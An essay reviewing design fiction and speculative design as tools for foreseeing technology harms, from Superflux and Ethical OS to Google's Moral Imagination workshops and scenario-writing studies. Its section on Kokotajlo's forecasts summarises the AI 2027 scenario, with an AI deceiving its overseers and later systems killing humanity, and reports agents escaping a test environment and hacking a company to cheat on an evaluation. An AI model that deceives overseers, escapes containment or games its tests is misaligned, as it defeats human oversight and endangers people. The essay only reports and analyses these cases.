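Superflux, the London studio founded by Anab Jain and Jon Ardern, looked at civilian drones two years before *Slaughterbots*. Its *Drone Aviary* (2015), an installation at the Victoria and Albert Museum with an accompanying film, presented five machines for a future city: a flying billboard, a traffic warden, a security guard, a news gatherer and a camera for selfies. These drones cause harm without exploding, as each collects a little more information about the people below until a walk down the street involves dealing with several companies and a police force.

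Police drones have become ordinary in some places. Chula Vista, California, began sending them to emergency calls in 2018. The flying billboard has not caught on. The drones that have changed the most lives since 2015 are weapons, which Superflux left out because it was asking about civilian life. The omission is not exactly a mistake, but it shows how much a project's brief can exclude before the design work begins.

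*Uninvited Guests* (2015), a short film by the same studio, is closer to Morning Call. Its main character, Thomas, is 70 and lives alone. His children send him a smart fork that monitors his diet, a walking stick that counts his steps and a sensor that checks his sleep, and the devices send him nagging messages whenever he falls short. So he pokes the fork into a healthy meal while eating what he likes, gets a young neighbor to take the stick for a walk, and piles books on the bed. The devices work as designed and give his children excellent numbers, but the children learn less about him than they would from a weekly phone call.

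Workers have since done much the same to their employers. In 2024 the bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. The resemblance is real but not very impressive, because a company had already shown a smart fork at a trade fair in 2013 and people have long gamed measurements. Superflux added the particular mechanism, a monitored person with a motive to deceive, which a list of privacy concerns would probably not include.

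### A toaster manual and a car window

Some artifacts contain no claims that events could test. In a January essay, Bleecker (2024) advised people who wonder about a world full of AI to make a toaster oven from that world, or its Quick Start Guide if they can't bend metal or write the software. Bleecker was looking for collaborators on a magazine from a possible AI future, and complained that essays about AI always come with a picture of a cyborg from a bad science fiction film.

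A Quick Start Guide is a good format for finding harms because its writer has to say what the owner must do first, what the owner must never do, and whom to call. But Bleecker's toaster implies no particular harm until somebody writes those pages. Checking whether ovens with AI exist in 2026 would teach a reader very little about the method.

Near Future Laboratory's advertisement for the Miguel Bay Driving Experience, the car-window game, raises a question about an absorbed passenger who suddenly has to drive. A very similar situation occurred on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The operator, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at a television show on a phone.

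The advertisement doesn't clearly count as a correct prediction, because it shows a happy customer and leaves the reader to imagine a crash. The hazard was also not new. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who only monitor an automatic system are badly prepared to take control of it. Still, the advertisement might have helped people who hadn't read her paper understand the problem quickly.

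### The Selfish Ledger

Nick Foster made the nine-minute film *The Selfish Ledger* with a colleague, David Murphy, in 2016 to show inside Google. Foster was head of design at X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, and had also been a partner in Near Future Laboratory. The public first saw the film in May 2018, when the technology site The Verge obtained and published it.

The film has almost no characters. A calm narrator compares the record of everything a person does with a device, the "ledger", to inherited biological information, then borrows Richard Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene to suggest that if a body is a temporary carrier for genes, a user may be one for data. At first, the user picks a goal, such as better health or a smaller environmental footprint, and the system recommends products and journeys that serve it. Next, the ledger detects gaps in its own records and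 tries to fill them. If it lacks the user's weight, it finds a bathroom scale the user might buy, and if no scale suits the user's taste, it designs one. By the end, ledgers pass from one generation to the next, and their operator steers the behavior of whole populations.

X told The Verge that the film was meant to be disturbing, that it used speculative design to provoke discussion, and that it was unrelated to any current or future product. Many outsiders read it as a plan. The narrator never objects to anything, so viewers can't tell from the film alone which reading is right. The ambiguity Dunne and Raby favor suits a gallery, but when the film comes from a company that already holds the data, it leaves the public unable to tell whether they are seeing a warning or a proposal.

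The early steps in the film have since happened. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, and Google gave its Gemini assistant a similar memory that August. In the film's decisive step, the system pursues information for its own benefit, which a memory feature does not do. Inherited ledgers remain fiction. The film therefore looks prophetic if it is judged as a prediction of AI that remembers its users, but not if it is judged as a prediction of data with a purpose of its own.

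### The Ethical OS scenarios

The Institute for the Future, a forecasting nonprofit in California, and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, published the *Ethical OS* toolkit in August 2018 for people who build technology. It has 14 short scenarios, a checklist of eight "risk zones" such as disinformation, addiction and algorithmic bias, and strategies for making companies behave better. Team members read a scenario, discuss what worries them, and ask what they would do today if they knew it was coming.

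In one scenario, a large social media company buys a major American bank and uses people's social data to judge their creditworthiness. The harm comes from combining two businesses that are each acceptable alone. A person loses a cheap loan because of who their friends are, and cannot fix this by paying bills on time. In another scenario, face recognition becomes an everyday tool for dating and shopping, so strangers can learn who someone is by looking at them.

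Facebook never bought a bank, but it announced a digital currency, Libra, in June 2019 and abandoned the project in early 2022 after regulators objected. This could count as half a hit, because a social media company tried to move into finance, or as a miss, because nobody's friends affected their interest rate. Face recognition for identifying strangers did spread. The *New York Times* revealed in 2020 that Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs for the purpose, but a Russian app called FindFace had already been matching photographs of strangers to social media profiles since 2016.

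The institute said it built the scenarios from "signals", early examples of change that its researchers had already noticed, including fake videos made with AI. This makes the toolkit useful for a team that hasn't followed these changes, but it also means that later events matching the scenarios are poor evidence of foresight.

### Two histories of the future by Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* describes each year from 2022 to 2026, whereas most design fiction avoids dates. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and left in 2024, wrote it for a workshop on short future histories. He posted it on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Its readers were mainly other people who worried about AI.

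The text describes chatbots becoming fun but erratic in 2022, investors growing excited in 2023, and companies in 2024 refining their models instead of building much larger ones. Kokotajlo guessed that the biggest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The guess could have been wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the research group Epoch AI later gave roughly the same estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023.

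The harm in the story is mostly political. Governments and parties use AI to write propaganda and to censor, each side trains its systems on material it approves of, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories where people rarely see the other side's arguments. These predictions are much harder to score because China and Russia already restricted the internet in 2021, and people on the left and right already read different things. Without a measure of how much AI added, readers can judge the predictions confirmed or refuted as they please.

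Kokotajlo predicted one development too late. He expected AI to reach the level of expert humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero ranked in the top 10% of regular players in an online league in November 2022. Jonny Spicer, who graded the text's statements about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), rightly found the record impressive. However, Spicer had to divide loose prose into separate predictions after learning what had happened, and a different grader might have divided it differently.

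*AI 2027* (April 2025) is longer and much more famous. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, and addressed it to the public and officials. It borders on design fiction because it describes an invented company, OpenBrain, and a series of invented products, but the authors also meant it as a forecast and published estimates to support it.

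In the story, OpenBrain trains AI systems to speed up its AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and by 2027 the researchers can no longer follow the work. One system, Agent-4, develops goals its makers did not intend, and the makers catch it deceiving them. A committee must then decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps going, later systems win everyone's trust, and in 2030 they kill almost all of humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and people survive, but very few people hold power.

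In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own forecasters judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. On one measure, SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software faults, they had expected a score of 85% in mid-2025, but the best models that August scored about 75%. The forecasters had an interest in grading themselves well, but they still reported that they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

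An escape resembling the one considered in the story also happened early. In the story's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Gordon recounts that in July 2026, two experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They were apparently looking for tools to help them cheat on a test of their hacking skills, rather than trying to survive.

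The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on later steps, especially an AI with hidden goals deceiving its overseers for years, and a good record on coding tests is only weak evidence about those steps. If 2027 passes without dramatic changes, that would not refute the authors either. They said that 2027 was their single most likely year for the most dramatic changes, but that their median estimates were later. That position is reasonable, though the year in the title makes it easy to miss.

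### Why a hit proves little

The makers in all of these cases worked from things they could already see, such as a smart fork, a face-matching app or the parts of a killer drone. Anyone who extends several existing trends will be right about some of them, and a careful newspaper reader with no talent for fiction might have done as well.

Scenarios described broadly are also more likely to match later events, so a match is weaker evidence of foresight. "Slaughterbots" can describe many weapons, and "a social media company enters finance" describes Libra.

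Then there are the fictions nobody remembers. Suppose that designers publish 300 fictions about AI in a year, each showing three harms, and that 4% of those harms would turn up within a decade through luck and the continuation of old trends. The numbers are invented, but they give

300 × 3 × 0.04 = 36

hits without any foresight at all. Journalists will write about the 36 and nobody will write about the other 864. Fame selected the works discussed here as well, so their record can't stand in for the record of speculative artifacts generally.

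Some makers would answer that they never meant to predict, and Baumer and colleagues agree that a fiction written mainly as a story need not show predictive power. This is a fair defense, but a maker who uses it can't also claim credit when a fiction proves accurate.

A fair comparison would start from a complete set of works, such as every AI project in one exhibition or all 14 Ethical OS scenarios, so that nobody could leave out the failures. Before looking at later events, the scorers would write down what each work claims, what would count as a match and by what date. They would also need a baseline, such as a list of the harms a panel of engineers expected using only news from the month each work appeared. The fictions would earn credit for harms that came true and that the panel had missed. Finally, someone would have to take harms that did occur, such as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia,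 and check whether any fiction had shown them, because looking only at the fictions cannot reveal what all of them missed.

### Preaching to the converted

Even an accurate warning is of little use if it reaches only people who agree with it. Baumer and colleagues attribute this objection to Reviewer 4, an imaginary and very rude referee who recommends rejecting an imaginary paper. Reviewer 4 says that engineers ignore provocative designs, that the people who enjoy them already know about the issues, and that twenty years of critical design have produced some publications and a few unread books. Such work, the reviewer says, "will at best comfort and amuse likeminded people." Baumer and colleagues call the tone offensive and their reviews deliberate caricatures, but concede that critics often dismiss critical design this way.

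They also quote the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who argues that political denunciation presupposes a duped public waiting for somebody to enlighten it. If people already know how things stand, telling them again changes nothing. A bigger audience could in principle solve the problem Reviewer 4 raised, but it could not solve the one Fisher describes.

*Slaughterbots* has had tens of millions of views, which does not fit easily with Reviewer 4's small circle of admirers, although the count doesn't show what viewers believed beforehand. Russell made the film partly because a defense official had misunderstood the subject, so at least one intended viewer lacked information. Scharre watched it and remained unpersuaded, but the argument became much better because he responded with four assumptions that anyone can check. *The Selfish Ledger* and *Ethical OS* also had audiences other than those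 Reviewer 4 has in mind, in their case people inside the technology industry.

Practitioners reply that a built object helps people understand things that a report leaves vague. In an essay discussed in *week 42 / 2026* (Raven, 2026), Superflux's Jon Ardern supports this with a psychology experiment from the 1970s. John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read a list of oddly abstract instructions to about fifty people. Those who learned beforehand that the instructions were for washing clothes remembered about six of nearly twenty, while those who learned it afterwards or never remembered about three. Ardern concludes that people need context when they receive information, and describes Superflux's films and installations as "rooms" that provide it.

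The experiment is good evidence that context helps, but the context was a short remark about laundry, not a specially built room. So a report with a clear first sentence might work as well as an installation, and cost much less. Remembering a passage also doesn't mean that a reader has changed their mind about it.

Jain offers a different defense, arguing that speculative design can still be a source of hope in dark times. She was interviewed for *"In these conditions, how can we be optimistic?" asks Anab Jain* (Aouf, 2026) in September 2026, when she won a design innovation medal at the London Design Festival. Her argument answers Fisher better than it answers Reviewer 4, because people who already know what is wrong may have no use for another denunciation but might have some use for a picture of what else could happen. However, offering hope is different from giving early warning, and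 a work could do the first without identifying any harms.

The objection matters less for a team that only wants a list of harms. The aide in the Morning Call example could point out the coaching problem without changing her opinion of the service. A like-minded audience is still a risk because its members tend to have the same fears. People who are all worried about drones that recognize faces may never discuss propane tanks.

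## Workshops with technologists, and whether products changed

Engineers and product managers can change a product before anyone uses it, so companies and universities have brought speculative artifacts directly to them. Reports on these workshops describe very different kinds of success. A single scale makes them easier to compare, shown here with the invented service Morning Call:

- **Participants liked it.** The engineers say it was their best training day in years.
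- **They named new concerns.** Somebody points out that polite clients will lose visits.
- **They revised a concept.** The team rewrites its plan so that no score can cancel a visit until a nurse has checked on the client.
- **They changed a shipped product.** Clients who use the service now get that check.

None of these effects guarantees the next. A team can name forty concerns and still ship the product unchanged. Software can now generate lists of harms in minutes, so a list alone is worth less than it used to be. The scale measures how far an effect went, not how good the evidence for it is.

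### A session at Google

Google has the longest record. Between 2019 and 2025, its Moral Imagination program held more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people on engineering, product and research teams. The people behind the program have written two papers about it. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) argues for the method, and *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why sessions succeed or fail.

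In this program, moral imagination means the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that raise new options or considerations. The idea draws on the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, who argues that people often do wrong because they have defined a problem too narrowly, without breaking any obvious rule. An engineer who thinks ethics is the legal department's responsibility has defined the job too narrowly, and the program tries to change that.

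A workshop lasts one or two days. Teams volunteer, usually because a team lead or product manager asks for a session. Facilitators first meet that person to learn about the project, then write a technomoral scenario, which imagines the team's technology some years from now to bring out moral conflicts.

The 2023 version has four steps. In the first, team members explain why they do this work and describe a world in which their technology has succeeded everywhere. They choose the values that matter most to them and check whether their current plans serve those values. The makers of Morning Call might choose independence and safety, then realize that they want clients to live as they please but also want to know whether those clients have eaten breakfast.

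The second step introduces a scenario set 5 or 10 years in the future, which ends on a cliffhanger. For Morning Call, it might be set in 2036, when the county has stopped sending nurses to assess anyone. Joan Pryce has had excellent scores for years, and this morning she does not pick up. Small groups take on roles and argue against each other. They also do an exercise based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to judge an arrangement without knowing what place they will have in it. In another, they read a harm taxonomy, a published list of types of harm, and brainstorm how their work could cause them and what they could do instead.

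This combination makes it hard to tell what the story contributes. If an engineer names a new harm during the workshop, the cause could be the scenario, the role-play, the taxonomy or simply time away from usual work, and neither paper separates these effects.

In the third step, facilitators present moral theories as ways to look at a problem from several angles, and the team applies them to a trade-off it found earlier. In the last step, participants write "responsibility objectives", each of which commits the team to a particular investigation, design change or review. A team can copy these into its objectives and key results, the targets Google teams set for themselves, or into the product's requirements document. One for Morning Call might be "By June, compare 200 scores with what a nurse finds on a visit", and somebody could check in July whether the team had done it.

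### Why engineers stop listening

The 2026 paper attributes a session's success or failure to "epistemic trust", the degree to which participants find the workshop, its facilitators and its content credible and worth taking seriously. Epistemic trust has five dimensions, and the table gives one example of how a session can fail on each.

| Dimension | What participants need to see | How it can fail | What facilitators can do |
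|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethics bears on decisions they actually make | The scenario is so far ahead that engineers don't recognize their own technology | Tailor the scenario to the project |
| Inclusivity | Junior and non-technical people can disagree | A senior manager speaks first and everyone defers | Collect written answers before anyone speaks |
| Agency | The problem is theirs to deal with | They call it a policy decision or a matter for lawyers | Return to what the team itself controls |
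| Authority | The facilitators understand the technology | A facilitator proposes a machine-learning fix that experts abandoned years ago | Bring a second facilitator with technical expertise |
| Alignment | Ethics supports their work | Good ideas never reach the project's documents | Write commitments into the team's own plans |

Lange and colleagues list 24 such failures. Twenty belong to a single dimension, and the other four arise when success on one dimension causes trouble on another. Facilitators who speak the engineers' language fluently gain authority, but they may also start to accept the engineers' assumptions. Calling on quiet people by name gives them a chance to speak, but some reply with as few words as possible. A facilitator who presents ethics as good for the product wins the team's cooperation, but finds it harder to suggest that the team shouldn't build the product. This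 last failure is the most serious for anyone looking for harms, because not building the product may be the only remedy for the worst of them.

In the interviews, tailoring the scenario to the project stood out as the most powerful single factor in a workshop's success. Scenarios set further in the future could show more social change but were less relevant to the team's daily decisions. Some senior engineers found role-play silly, and some junior staff felt uncomfortable doing it in front of colleagues, though one willing participant was usually enough to bring the others along. Philosophical terms such as "deontology" caused more trouble. They alienated engineers in early workshops, so the facilitators switched to plain language.

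The paper ends with nine sensible design principles. Facilitators should tailor the content to the project, present the session as a shared inquiry instead of a correction, and know both ethics and the technology. They should spread speaking time among the participants, leave responsibility with them, and challenge assumptions without attacking people. They should also agree on goals beforehand, record the results in documents the team already uses, and explain to professionals why role-play is worth their time.

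Lange and colleagues call all this practitioner hypotheses, and they have not tested whether any principle prevents the failures they pair it with. Their evidence consists of workshop documents, facilitators' notes, interviews, and one researcher's observation of ten sessions. The facilitators helped interpret the record of their own work, and every author has worked for Google. Participation was voluntary, so the data leave out the teams most hostile to ethics workshops. But this makes the failures more believable, because they happened among people who had mostly chosen to come.

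### What changed at Google

Neither paper names a product that shipped differently because of a workshop. In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were making a conceptual case and were studying the method's efficacy in other work. Three years later, they still had no formal evaluation of outcomes. Facilitators had followed up with some teams to ask whether they had carried out their objectives, but not systematically.

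Two anonymized episodes in the 2026 paper come closest to a concrete change. In one, a product team that was rebuilding its technology found the planned exercises about as useful as a rigid checklist, so the facilitators dropped the agenda and asked which technical problem worried the team most. The discussion brought out a conflict between scaling and fairness that the team had been avoiding, and the team committed to revised responsibility objectives for its next development cycle. This counts as a revised plan, but the account ends before anyone acts on it. The episode is also weak evidence for speculative artifacts, because the progress came after the facilitators had dropped their agenda.

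In the other episode, a team had just written its objectives for a business product when a corporate restructuring changed the project. The team eventually shelved the objectives. It had also made a presentation, which interested neighboring teams, and an internal website where discussion continued. Lange and colleagues describe the workshop's effect as resilient, but a less generous reading is that only the discussion lasted.

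They also report that objectives that reached a team's planning documents tended to get sustained attention in later discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation had little visible effect afterward. This is plausible, but the teams that wrote objectives into their plans may have cared most to begin with.

Some products may well have changed without anyone publishing it. A company has little reason to announce that it nearly released something harmful, and the facilitators promised participants confidentiality. But outsiders can't credit the program with changes that nobody has reported.

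### Product reviews by people who never bought the product

Judgment Call is a card game for technology teams that needs much less preparation. In *Judgment Call the Game*, Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019) combined design fiction with value sensitive design, which tries to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Players choose a real or fictional product and list the people it affects directly, affects indirectly or excludes. According to the online guide *Judgment Call The Game*, each player then draws cards that include a star rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's ethical principles. The player writes a review of the product as that stakeholder, and the group discusses the reviews.

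Suppose a designer of Morning Call draws cards for two stars, the home-care aide and fairness. The review might read: "Two stars. My clients like the voice. I lost eleven visits this month because four of them said they had slept well, so now I tell them to mention their knees." To write this, the designer has to imagine the aide losing income, why that happened and how a sensible person would respond. A five-star card could reveal as much, because a scheduler delighted with the savings might mention where they came from.

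The format resembles a premortem because the reviewer writes as if the consequences have already happened. Its main weakness is that a designer has to invent the aide's opinion, and the cards don't include what a real aide would know.

Ballard and colleagues tried the game in two industry workshops and reported that it helped players consider different perspectives and identify ethical concerns. This does not quite show that players named new concerns. Showing that would require a record of what each team was already worried about.

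### A year with a carmaker

*Design Fiction in a Corporate Setting* (2023) discusses failure more candidly than most work in the field. The researchers spent over a year with a carmaker imagining the near future of self-driving cars, and told their stories through 24 artifacts, including a city map and quick start guides. They found that the work drifted toward affirmative design, which reinforces the status quo. The company thought in terms of products, and the researchers had to justify the project by producing concrete innovations. The speculation raised interesting questions, but these remained difficult to turn into specific design decisions.

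This project got as far on the scale as naming concerns. It is valuable partly because such reports are rare. Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) observed that most scholarship on design fiction workshops reports the apparently successful outputs. They looked instead at mild disagreements in five of their own workshops, and found that the disagreements helped participants discuss their differing values. If researchers mostly write up their successes, the published record probably makes such workshops look more productive than they are.

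Design fiction can influence a company's plans when the aim is to find opportunities. In *Situated*, Marta Cuciurean-Zapan, a designer at the consultancy IDEO, describes a client project about personal mobility 15 years ahead. The team made four animated stories about possible futures and used them to choose field research sites, including Nairobi and Seoul. One prop was a cardboard circle with removable stars representing a person's rank, calculated from sources such as social media and job reviews. People with a higher rank would get better access to tools and job offers. The project identified long-term opportunities for the client and produced near-term designs as first steps toward them.

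The prop could easily have started a discussion of harm, since a person with a bad review might lose the tools needed to earn a better one. But Cuciurean-Zapan does not report that the client dropped any idea because of such a harm. The two projects suggest that companies act more easily on a fiction that shows something they could sell than on one that shows something they should leave out. Two projects are too few to establish this, but companies have an obvious incentive to behave this way, because innovation budgets pay for new features and seldom for removing them.

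Companies may also ask for evidence that speculation can't provide, such as the proportion of users who have a problem with a product that doesn't exist. *From "What's the Proportion of Users Who…" to "What-If…"* (Ronceray, 2026) offers techniques for employees who want to explore futures from the bottom up in a cautious manufacturing organization.

### Computing students write television

The Black Mirror Writers Room is an exercise for future technologists, who do not yet have products to change. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, named it after *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, when she created it. Small groups of students choose an issue such as algorithmic bias, imagine where the technology might go next, ask who could be harmed, and decide whose story would make the best warning. They then write an episode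 blurb on a slide that looks like a Netflix page. Afterwards they discuss a "Light Mirror" version, in which people take steps to prevent the harm.

For *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, Klassen and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 university instructors who had used this exercise or a similar one. The instructors found it fun and engaging, and some liked that it let them teach ethics without lecturing about it. One machine-learning instructor, for instance, was comfortable explaining algorithms but reluctant to tell students what was right.

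Some episodes contained quite specific harms. In one, an autistic applicant who doesn't make eye contact fails an interview conducted by AI, and the result effectively bars the applicant from any future job. In a list of harms, this might appear only as "bias in hiring", which leaves out that a single judgment could follow someone from one employer to the next. But the students had been reading about AI and hiring, so the episode may be better evidence that they understood the reading than that they had discovered a harm. Several instructors used the exercise late in the course to let students show that understanding.

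None of the instructors' specific examples involved race, and most of the instructors said their classes had few students of color. Morgan Ames, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that people rely heavily on their own experience when they speculate, and often imagine the user as a middle-class white person. Neil Ernst of the University of Victoria said that some students may come from countries where the secret police already use face recognition, so an exercise that treats this as an imaginary dystopia could distress them.

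The interviews are good evidence that these instructors liked the exercise and fairly good evidence that students named concerns. But Klassen and Fiesler did not interview students, and they recruited instructors who had put their names on a shared list, talked about the exercise publicly or responded to an announcement. Instructors who tried it once and disliked it were probably less likely to be interviewed. Klassen and Fiesler themselves write that it may be "a stretch" to think one session will affect students deeply or permanently.

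### Designers who revised their concepts

The AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit has the most detailed evidence that designers revised their concepts, although it contains no story and is less closely related to design fiction than the other methods. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes the toolkit, which is for designers who are still deciding what an AI product should do. It includes a library of eight AI capabilities, such as "detect" and "forecast", 24 cards that link values to possible harms, and a blank map with two axes. Designers place two cards on the map and see where their idea falls between them.

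First, 30 designers watched video demonstrations and rated the toolkit on a seven-point scale. They gave it 6.47 for usefulness but only 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many did not want to leave their usual design software to use a separate website, so the researchers rebuilt the toolkit inside that software.

Twelve other designers then spent about 45 minutes on an assigned brief about either students' well-being or loneliness in cities. One sketched an AI that would suggest a break whenever it detected stress. Placing the "autonomy" card next to "creativity support" made the designer realize that the system took a choice away from the student in the name of helping, so the designer restructured the whole concept. Another had given every resident a personalized neighborhood feed, then wondered whether people who each saw a different neighborhood were really living together. That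 designer kept the personal feeds and added a shared one without an algorithm.

The researchers also report that designers who encountered harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantive revisions, defined as changes to the concept's core direction, compared with 1.84 for those who encountered the cards later. If the comparison held up, it would support showing teams possible harms early. But the designers moved through the toolkit as they liked, so those who picked up harm cards early may have been more willing to question their ideas. They also had more time left to revise them.

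The reported averages of 3.26 and 1.84 revisions per person are odd. If each revision counts as one, a group's average is its total revisions divided by the number of people, and no group of 12 or fewer can produce either figure. The nearest possible averages are 3.25 and 1.83. Either the researchers counted revisions in a more complicated way or the figures contain an error, so the comparison is weak evidence.

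The individual accounts are more convincing because they explain what changed and why. But no comparison group worked without the cards, and designers often change their minds in the first 45 minutes of a project. The participants were also revising practice concepts that no company intended to build. Nobody had promised the stress detector to a customer or spent six months training it, so the participants lost nothing by dropping it.

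The table grades each program by the furthest effect anyone has reported.

| Program | Participants | Furthest reported effect | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Imagination | Google teams | Revised a plan, in one anonymized episode | People who developed or ran the program |
| Judgment Call | Industry teams | Named concerns | The game's designers |
| Carmaker project | An automobile manufacturer | Named concerns | The researchers who worked on it |
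| Mobility project | A client of IDEO | Developed new concepts, but not in response to harms | An IDEO designer |
| Black Mirror Writers Room | Computing students | Named concerns | Instructors who used it or a similar exercise |
| AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit | 12 professional designers | Revised practice concepts | The toolkit's creators |

No program has reported a change to a shipped product. In nearly every row, the people reporting the effect also developed or ran the method, so even the more modest grades rely on observers with a stake in the results.

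### Researchers who stayed in the laboratory

Socio-Technical Integration Research has a better record of documented changes and usually involves no fiction. A social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory for weeks or months and regularly asks its researchers about the decisions they are making. Lange and colleagues summarize studies in a variety of laboratories that found "modulations", or changes in what researchers considered or did because of these conversations. They also cite work that found modulations over shorter periods.

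The comparison requires care because "modulation" covers changes in both thought and action. A chemist who starts to wonder where a solvent goes after an experiment could count as an example, and so could one who switches to a safer solvent. Even a change in laboratory practice is far from a change in a product people buy.

Even so, the embedded scholar has a large advantage over a workshop facilitator. The scholar is present when a decision is made, can ask about it that afternoon, and can see next month whether the chemist really changed solvents. A facilitator leaves after a day or two and may never learn what the team did. Some of the difference between the two records may therefore come from how long anyone kept looking. A company could combine the two approaches by running a technomoral scenario with a team and then having somebody attend its planning meetings for three months.

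### The charge of ethics as display

Critics argue that such workshops let a company look responsible while its executives go on deciding what to build and sell as before. The workshops take only a day or two of its engineers' time, and the company can tell the public it has held dozens. The participants may be sincere, which makes the display more convincing. A workshop can also narrow the discussion to what its participants control. Morning Call's engineers could spend two productive days on how the agent should respond to a confused client, even though the worst harm comes from a payment rule that their sales department negotiated with the county.

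Lange and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that trust depends partly on fitting in with engineers' goals, and that a workshop can legitimize those goals. Turning an ethical commitment into a project target makes it easier to track, but may also reduce it to whatever fits the existing schedule. The facilitators work for the company whose products they question. Workshops also cannot settle conflicts between profit and the public interest that need governance at a higher level. Lange and colleagues therefore describe team-level trust as necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation.

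Some decisions at Google are made far above the level of a product team. The 2023 paper described the workshops as part of an approach guided by the company's AI principles. In February 2025, Google removed from those principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons. No product team could have prevented that change by writing better responsibility objectives, though the change does not show that the workshops were a sham.

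The main defense of the workshops is that Lange and colleagues present them as a complement to binding review, not a replacement for it. Review boards and compliance controls mostly take effect late in development, while a workshop can reach a team that is still choosing what to build. Participants may then identify problems earlier and make better use of the formal review. This is a sensible division of labor. A workshop couldn't stop anyone from adopting Morning Call's payment rule, but participants could question it a year before a review board could stop the project, by which time the county might have signed a contract.

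However, this defense depends on the review having real power, because an earlier conversation adds little protection if the board approves nearly everything. Neither paper compares the review outcomes of teams that had attended a workshop with those of teams that had not.

Outside pressure can also change a product, whether or not its engineers trust an ethics facilitator. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, and it cited uncertainty about regulation as one reason for the shutdown.

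Google could answer much of the charge with records it probably already has in part. Without identifying any products, it could publish how many responsibility objectives its teams wrote, how many they had carried out a year later, and how many they dropped when a deadline approached.

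## Workshops and surveys with the public and affected groups

A designer who plays a home-care aide in a card game has to guess what a real aide knows. Some researchers prefer to ask the people a technology would affect, such as aides, patients or newspaper readers, mostly through workshops or surveys.

In a workshop, a small group makes an artifact together, often in an afternoon. A facilitator supplies a starting point, keeps time and leads a discussion at the end. Participants can build on each other's remarks. If one aide says that clients would groan on the phone, another might remember that hers already do this with the doctor. But confident people talk more, and a group can settle on whatever nobody objects to. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that put people from different sectors and backgrounds into groups of seven to nine. The organizers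 chose not to seek consensus because groups that aim for agreement tend to suppress minority views.

Scenario writing at scale can include more people than a workshop, but it leaves out the conversation. Each person writes a short story alone, usually online. Researchers then code the stories by labeling each passage that describes a harm, which lets them compare a hundred stories at once. Because participants write alone, they can't talk over each other, but researchers also can't ask them what an unclear sentence meant.

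### 119 stories about the news

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used scenario writing to study how generative AI might harm the news. In August and September 2023 they collected stories from 156 residents of European Union countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third of the writers were ordinary news consumers, a third were content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third were information technology workers, whom the study calls technology developers.

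The researchers asked participants for a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, with characters who had goals and a plot that led to some harm to the news environment. The main character had to belong to the writer's own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. The researchers paid everyone £11 and offered another £2 for the top tenth of stories, which they chose for being creative, specific, believable and plausible.

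The researchers also worried that people would use a chatbot to write their stories, so they blocked pasting into the text box. They later checked for four signs of chatbot use, including a high score from AI-detection software and a suspiciously fast finish. They dropped 17 stories that showed at least two of these signs and 20 that were off topic, leaving 119.

Two of the researchers separately coded the same 30 stories, compared their labels and agreed on a scheme. One of them then coded the other 89, adding labels as new harms appeared, and the whole team discussed the result. The team identified 50 specific harms under ten themes: well-being, labor, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Another coder might have categorized some of the harms differently.

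Worse journalism appeared in nearly every story, and job loss was one of the most common harms. The stories also connected the two: a news company wants to save money, its journalists use AI to keep up, nobody checks the output properly, and readers get errors. In one story, a writer named Alejandro knows the AI may be unreliable and has to choose between using it anyway and spending the time on his own research.

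Kieslich and colleagues compared the harms they collected with earlier lists, which experts had mostly drawn up from published literature. They consider the economic situation of media workers and the moral trade-offs that result from it to be new. The economic part is somewhat less new than they suggest, since one expert exercise they cite had already listed labor and creativity. The moral trade-off is the more valuable finding because it explains why a conscientious journalist might publish something unchecked. It also affects the choice of remedy, since a course in AI ethics would not help Alejandro much if his main problem is a deadline.

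None of the 119 stories mentions the environmental harm AI causes, which several expert lists include. The writers may have left it out because the task was about news.

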